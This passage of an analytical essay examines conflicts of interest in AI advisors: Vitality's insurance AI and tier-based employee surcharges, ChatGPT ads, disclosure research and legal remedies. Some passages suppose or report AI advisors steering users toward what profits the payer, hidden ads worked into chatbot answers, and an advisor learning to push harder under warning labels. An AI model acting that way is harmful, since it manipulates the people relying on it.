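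Discovery's early figures don't suggest that the insurer is steering members away from expensive care, as one might expect it to. It reports that its South African system more than doubled visits to doctors. Business Day's *Discovery Life’s AI tool aims to aid early illness detection* (2026) reports that the company's life insurance arm prompted 14,775 clients to have screenings in 2025. These led to 47 claims for severe illness, 32 of them for cancers that doctors had caught early. The insurer had to pay those claims straight away, and its deputy chief executive said it was too soon to quantify any savings.

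Interests differ more over timing. A health insurer gains from Ruth's walks only while she is a customer. If one action would prevent £200 of claims next year and another £2,000 in 15 years, an insurer that expects her to leave within five years earns more from the first. A life insurer has more reason to consider her long-term health, because it gains if she lives longer. A company that pays her a pension for life would lose money on every extra year she lives.

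Some of what matters to Ruth also never appears in a claim. Visiting her housebound neighbour may do more for her than a walk, but the insurer has little reason to recommend it. Vitality and Google say that one aim of their partnership is to "boost loss ratios", the share of premiums that goes on claims. The consultancy Oliver Wyman's *AI is reshaping member engagement for health insurers* advises insurers to rank actions by "clinical and business value". When the two kinds of value point to different actions, the ranking depends on how much weight the insurer gives each, which members can't see.

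Choosing actions that people are likely to complete causes another problem, even if the insurer cares only about health. Here are two invented options for Ruth:

| | Benefit if she does it | Chance with a prompt | Chance without | Benefit × chance with a prompt | Benefit the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening walk | 3 | 80% | 70% | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Bowel cancer screening | 10 | 20% | 5% | 2.0 | 1.5 |

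An advisor that multiplied the benefit by the chance of completion would recommend the walk, although the prompt for screening does five times as much good. Recommending the walk would also give the company better completion figures. Vitality says its models handle cause and effect, so the software may account for the difference a prompt makes, but the brochure describes only the chance that someone completes an action.

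Data on how people respond to rewards could help insurers and others waste less money paying people for what they already do. An insurer that knows a member, Ruth, would walk for £2 a month need not offer her £10. But the insurer then keeps the £8 difference, and a neighbour who walks just as much may get more than Ruth because she is harder to persuade. Members who worked this out would have a reason to ignore a few prompts and wait for a better offer.

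### What Vitality's results can show

More than 210,000 people received a personalised action from Vitality between June 2025 and September 2026, and 54% completed at least one. Those who received recommendations were 1.4 times as likely to have bowel cancer screening and 3.3 times as likely to complete a mental well-being assessment. Randall reports these figures, which are Vitality's own, without saying how the company chose the people for comparison. Vitality's data also show that 97% of members found their AI reports useful, according to COVER's *Vitality sees rising preventative care engagement with AI*.

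The claim of a 5.5-fold rise in screening comes from comparing part of 2024 with part of 2025. Completion of Vitality's general health check rose by about that much, from 5% to 27% of eligible members, but mammograms only about doubled, from 10% to 21%. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the recommendations contributed. More screening isn't always better. Prostate screening, which rose from 5% to 25%, can lead men to be treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

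Roughly 1,500 people who took part in a personalised steps programme for at least five weeks went from about 4,900 steps a day to 6,900. These figures leave out anyone who quit sooner. In the UK version, the software selects members who have recently been inactive, some of whom would have become more active anyway. Vitality reports that activity among the least engaged members was still 73% higher nine weeks after its trial, but its announcement describes no control group.

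The strongest-sounding result is a 4% reduction in healthcare claims, which the actuarial firm Arbital Health reviewed. The study covered more than 40,000 members from five clients between 2018 and 2022 (Vitality, 2024), years before Vitality AI existed. It matched highly engaged members with less engaged ones of similar age, sex, location and number of chronic conditions. This matching can't remove differences in how much people want to be healthy, which made similar comparisons misleading in the Illinois example. Arbital found the calculations reasonable, but they don't replace a randomised trial, and there seems to be no published randomised trial of Vitality AI.

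### Charging employees by their behaviour

Vitality also sells US employers the Dynamic Contribution Manager, which ties what employees pay for health insurance to their Vitality tier. An employer can add a surcharge for Bronze members and give a discount to those in higher tiers. Employers already use simpler versions. The University of Southern California offered staff $300 off their 2025 premiums for reaching Silver (*2024 Reminder Health Assessment Incentive Factsheet*, 2024). Staff could reach it without exercising, by completing an online health review and an in-person check.

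Alan Pollard and Tanya Little, both Vitality executives, argue for such schemes in *Economic benefits of aligning employee health insurance contributions to controllable lifestyle behaviors* (Managed Healthcare Executive). Employees already pay more if they choose a more generous plan. Pollard and Little argue that habits such as smoking and inactivity are also choices that raise costs, so it is unfair to charge everyone the same. They add that the difference in price should not exceed the difference in costs caused by behaviour people can control.

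That limit is sensible but hard to apply. Ruth's bad knee affects how many steps she can take, and someone with two jobs has less time to exercise. Someone may be in a low tier because she is ill, busy, private about her health or not interested, and the surcharge is the same in every case.

Employers gain from the scheme whether or not anyone gets healthier. Vitality's calculator tells them they will "win under all engagement scenarios". In its worked example, the employer gains $508 per employee, of which $184 comes from employees paying more and $324 from lower claims. Pollard and Little acknowledge that if nobody changes, the employer's gain comes entirely from employees with "poor" behaviour paying more.

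Income from surcharges can weaken an employer's reason to help people improve. For example, a firm with 1,000 employees might pay their medical claims itself, at an average of $9,000 each. It charges 600 Bronze members an extra $450 a year and gives 100 Platinum members $450 off, while the other 300 pay the normal price. If 200 people moved from Bronze to Silver, the firm would lose $90,000 a year in surcharges.

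| | Extra paid by employees | Saved on claims | Employer's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changes | $225,000 | $0 | $225,000 |
| 200 people move up, saving $720 each | $135,000 | $144,000 | $279,000 |
| 200 people move up, saving $360 each | $135,000 | $72,000 | $207,000 |
| 200 people move up, with no effect on claims | $135,000 | $0 | $135,000 |

The employer gains in every row, but it gains more when people move up from Bronze only if each of them saves it more than the $450 surcharge. Otherwise, it makes more money when they stay at Bronze, and it has little reason to fix an advisor that keeps sending Ruth on walks she can't manage.

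The $720 figure is $9,000 multiplied by the 8% gap between Bronze and Silver in Vitality's calculator. Vitality (2025) reports that an outside body, the Validation Institute, confirmed that people in higher tiers go on to have lower claims. This is evidence that the tier predicts costs, but moving up may not reduce them, because healthier people may find it easier to earn points. If that explained half of the gap, both the saving and the fair limit under Pollard and Little's rule would fall to $360.

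The same announcement promotes the tier as a tool for sorting people by risk and for setting their premiums and the fees they pay for treatment. So a record that Vitality collects to encourage members can also determine what they pay. Vitality's *Leading engagement where wellbeing meets care* describes dashboards that show employers results for groups of staff. Grouping the results gives individuals some protection, but an employer that charges by tier has to deduct the right amount from each person's pay, which may reveal that person's tier to whoever runs the payroll.

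The brochure also says the rewards draw on people's "fear of losing out", so an employee may follow the advice only to avoid a surcharge.

### Advertisements beside the advice

Whoever controls an advisor can also profit from a user's decision without offering her any reward. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for US adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. By October it had extended them to 89 countries, and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

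In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads will not influence ChatGPT's answers and will be separate and clearly labelled. It also says that it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that OpenAI chooses ads using the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past reactions to ads. According to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026), a separate language model infers what the user wants over several messages and runs the auction between advertisers.

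Even if OpenAI keeps all these promises, ads can influence a decision. If Daniel asks whether to resign, ChatGPT might give him a balanced answer with an ad for a recruitment site underneath. Recruiters make money when people change jobs, but nobody makes money from Daniel staying where he is, so nobody will buy an ad for it. The ads around many personal decisions will probably favour doing something over doing nothing.

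When it launched the test, OpenAI said it would not show ads near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics. This should keep ads away from Ruth's questions about blood sugar, but it could be hard to decide which conversations are about health. WeightWatchers is among the brands that found customers more cheaply in early trials, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*. It isn't clear where its ads appeared, but a conversation about low-calorie recipes may not count as one about health.

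Anthropic has decided against ads, and its statement *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of someone who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant with no ads would look for the cause, such as stress or a noisy room, but one that depends on ads also has a reason to look for something to sell her. Anthropic argues that even ads shown separately from the assistant's answers would reward a company for keeping people in the conversation. Forethought makes a similar argument about social media, where platforms earn more when people consume more.

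Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so it loses less by turning down ads than a company with a huge free service would. Subscriptions also give a company some reason to flatter its users, but the fee is the same whether Daniel resigns or stays, while a recruiter pays only if he resigns.

Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on the revenue. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has already changed his position on ads. In 2024 he called combining them with AI "uniquely unsettling", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. By November 2025 he was open to ads but said that letting advertisers pay for a higher ranking would be "catastrophic". For now the financial pressure looks modest. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports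 annualised ad revenue of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users, which is less than $1 per user a year.

### Whether anyone would notice a sponsored answer

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't check whether OpenAI has adjusted an answer to favour a product. In an experiment that supports this worry, Tang and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers and tested it on 179 people. *GenAI Advertising* reports that participants struggled to spot the ads and preferred the answers with hidden ads.

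OpenAI says it keeps ads out of answers, so this experiment doesn't describe ChatGPT today. But it suggests that if a company broke that promise, users would be unlikely to notice, and their ratings might even improve. People in the persuasion experiments were similarly poor at spotting false claims.

Outsiders could test the promise better than users can. Free users can turn off ads in return for fewer daily messages, which gives researchers two groups on the same plan. They could ask thousands of identical questions from both kinds of account and count how often a sponsor's product appears in the answers. If it appeared in 10% of answers from accounts without ads and 12% from accounts with them, about 4,000 answers from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. This test would miss a bias that affected all accounts equally, such as one from training. Researchers could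 look for that by comparing answers from before and after a company began to advertise.

### Bans on manipulation and limits on rewards

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harm people by exploiting their age, a disability or their social or economic situation.

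This could stop one of Forethought's "fallen angels" from selling an expensive loan to someone who is in debt and upset. It would probably not stop an insurer that openly pays Ruth to walk too much, because she knows about the payment. The Act's introductory text also says that common and lawful commercial practices, including advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. The Act may also not stop an advisor that costs each of a million people €20, since significant harm to any one of them would be hard to show.

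US federal rules from 2013 cap the reward that an employer's health plan can tie to a health-related standard at 30% of the cost of coverage, or 50% if the programme targets tobacco. If coverage for one person costs $9,000 a year, 30% is $2,700, six times the surcharge in the example above, so the cap rules out only very large penalties. It also doesn't apply to programmes that reward people just for taking part, such as by filling in a questionnaire.

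Another part of the same rules would help Ruth more. If a medical condition makes the standard unreasonably difficult for someone, the plan must offer another way to earn the reward. Ruth could ask for credit for swimming. But she would have to know about this right and tell somebody about her knee, and the right wouldn't cover walks she skipped to visit her neighbour. The rules also require a programme to be reasonably designed to promote health, but they don't require each recommendation to suit the person who receives it.

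Disability law separately requires that employees' answers to medical questions be voluntary. In 2017 a federal court found that the regulator had not justified its position that participation could still be voluntary with rewards of up to 30%. The court's objection was reasonable, because losing $2,700 gives someone on a low wage a strong reason to hand over medical details she would rather keep private.

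### Why disclosing a conflict can backfire

The obvious remedy for hidden interests is to disclose them. An advisor could tell Ruth that her insurer expects to save £40 if she takes up walking, or label a product as sponsored. Disclosure makes deception harder to sustain and gives journalists and regulators something to check.

Disclosing an advisor's conflict of interest may not protect the person who receives the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisors who had seen it up close. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was too high. These advisors suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was kept from the people they advised, and about $24 when it was disclosed. People who were told about the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, so they made worse estimates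 and earned less than those who weren't told.

One explanation is that advisors exaggerated because they expected their partners to discount what they said, as the insurer does in the walking example when Ruth subtracts 6 minutes. Another is that disclosure eased their consciences, since they had given fair warning. Software has no conscience, but disclosure could ease the consciences of the people who write its instructions. And if a company trained an advisor to maximise sales among users who see a warning label, the advisor could learn to push harder without anyone intending it.

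People can also feel pressure to follow advice after an advisor discloses a conflict of interest, because refusing might look like an accusation. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found this pressure, and found that it falls when people decide in private. Ruth would probably feel less awkward about distrusting an app than a doctor sitting opposite her.

A disclosure is more useful if Ruth can act on it. If it says only "Your insurer benefits if you follow this advice," she has to guess how much to discount the advice. She would do better with a list showing which action ranks first for her health alone, and whether the insurer's interests changed the order.

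### Loyalty, separation and the cost of saying no

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (Richards and Hartzog, 2021) proposes that companies should have to act in the best interests of the people who trust them with their data. Applied to Vitality AI, such a duty could forbid the insurer from ranking a profitable action above one that would do Ruth more good. It would also call into question raising her price based on what she tells the advisor.

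A court would still have to decide what her best interests are. Vitality could argue that walking is good for her, and it would usually be right. The duty would work best against clear abuses, such as recommending a worse pension to earn a commission, and poorly where reasonable people disagree about what matters. It also depends on someone being able to inspect how the software ranks its options.

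Keeping the advisor separate from the payer would avoid some of these disputes. Ruth could choose an independent advisor, and her insurer could pay her for exercise without seeing her conversations or being able to adjust the advice to suit itself. But if the insurer paid only for steps, Ruth would still lose money by swimming. Someone also has to pay for independent advice, and the German investors mostly ignored it even when it was free.

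The last remedy is a right to refuse without penalty. It would protect people whose reasons for refusing are good but private, and it would make adherence more informative, because those who followed the advice would more often be people who agreed with it. A ban on surcharges alone wouldn't be enough, because an employer could replace a normal price of $1,500 and a $450 surcharge with a normal price of $1,950 and a $450 discount, and everyone would pay what they paid before.

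A real right to refuse would have to cover discounts too, but that would also end rewards that help people do what they already want to do. A narrower right seems better. Employers and insurers could still offer small rewards, but they would have to accept several ways of earning them, and they could not use a refusal to set a price or tell a manager about one. Ruth might still lose £10 for spending the evening with her neighbour, but she wouldn't have to explain herself to get next year's insurance at the normal price.
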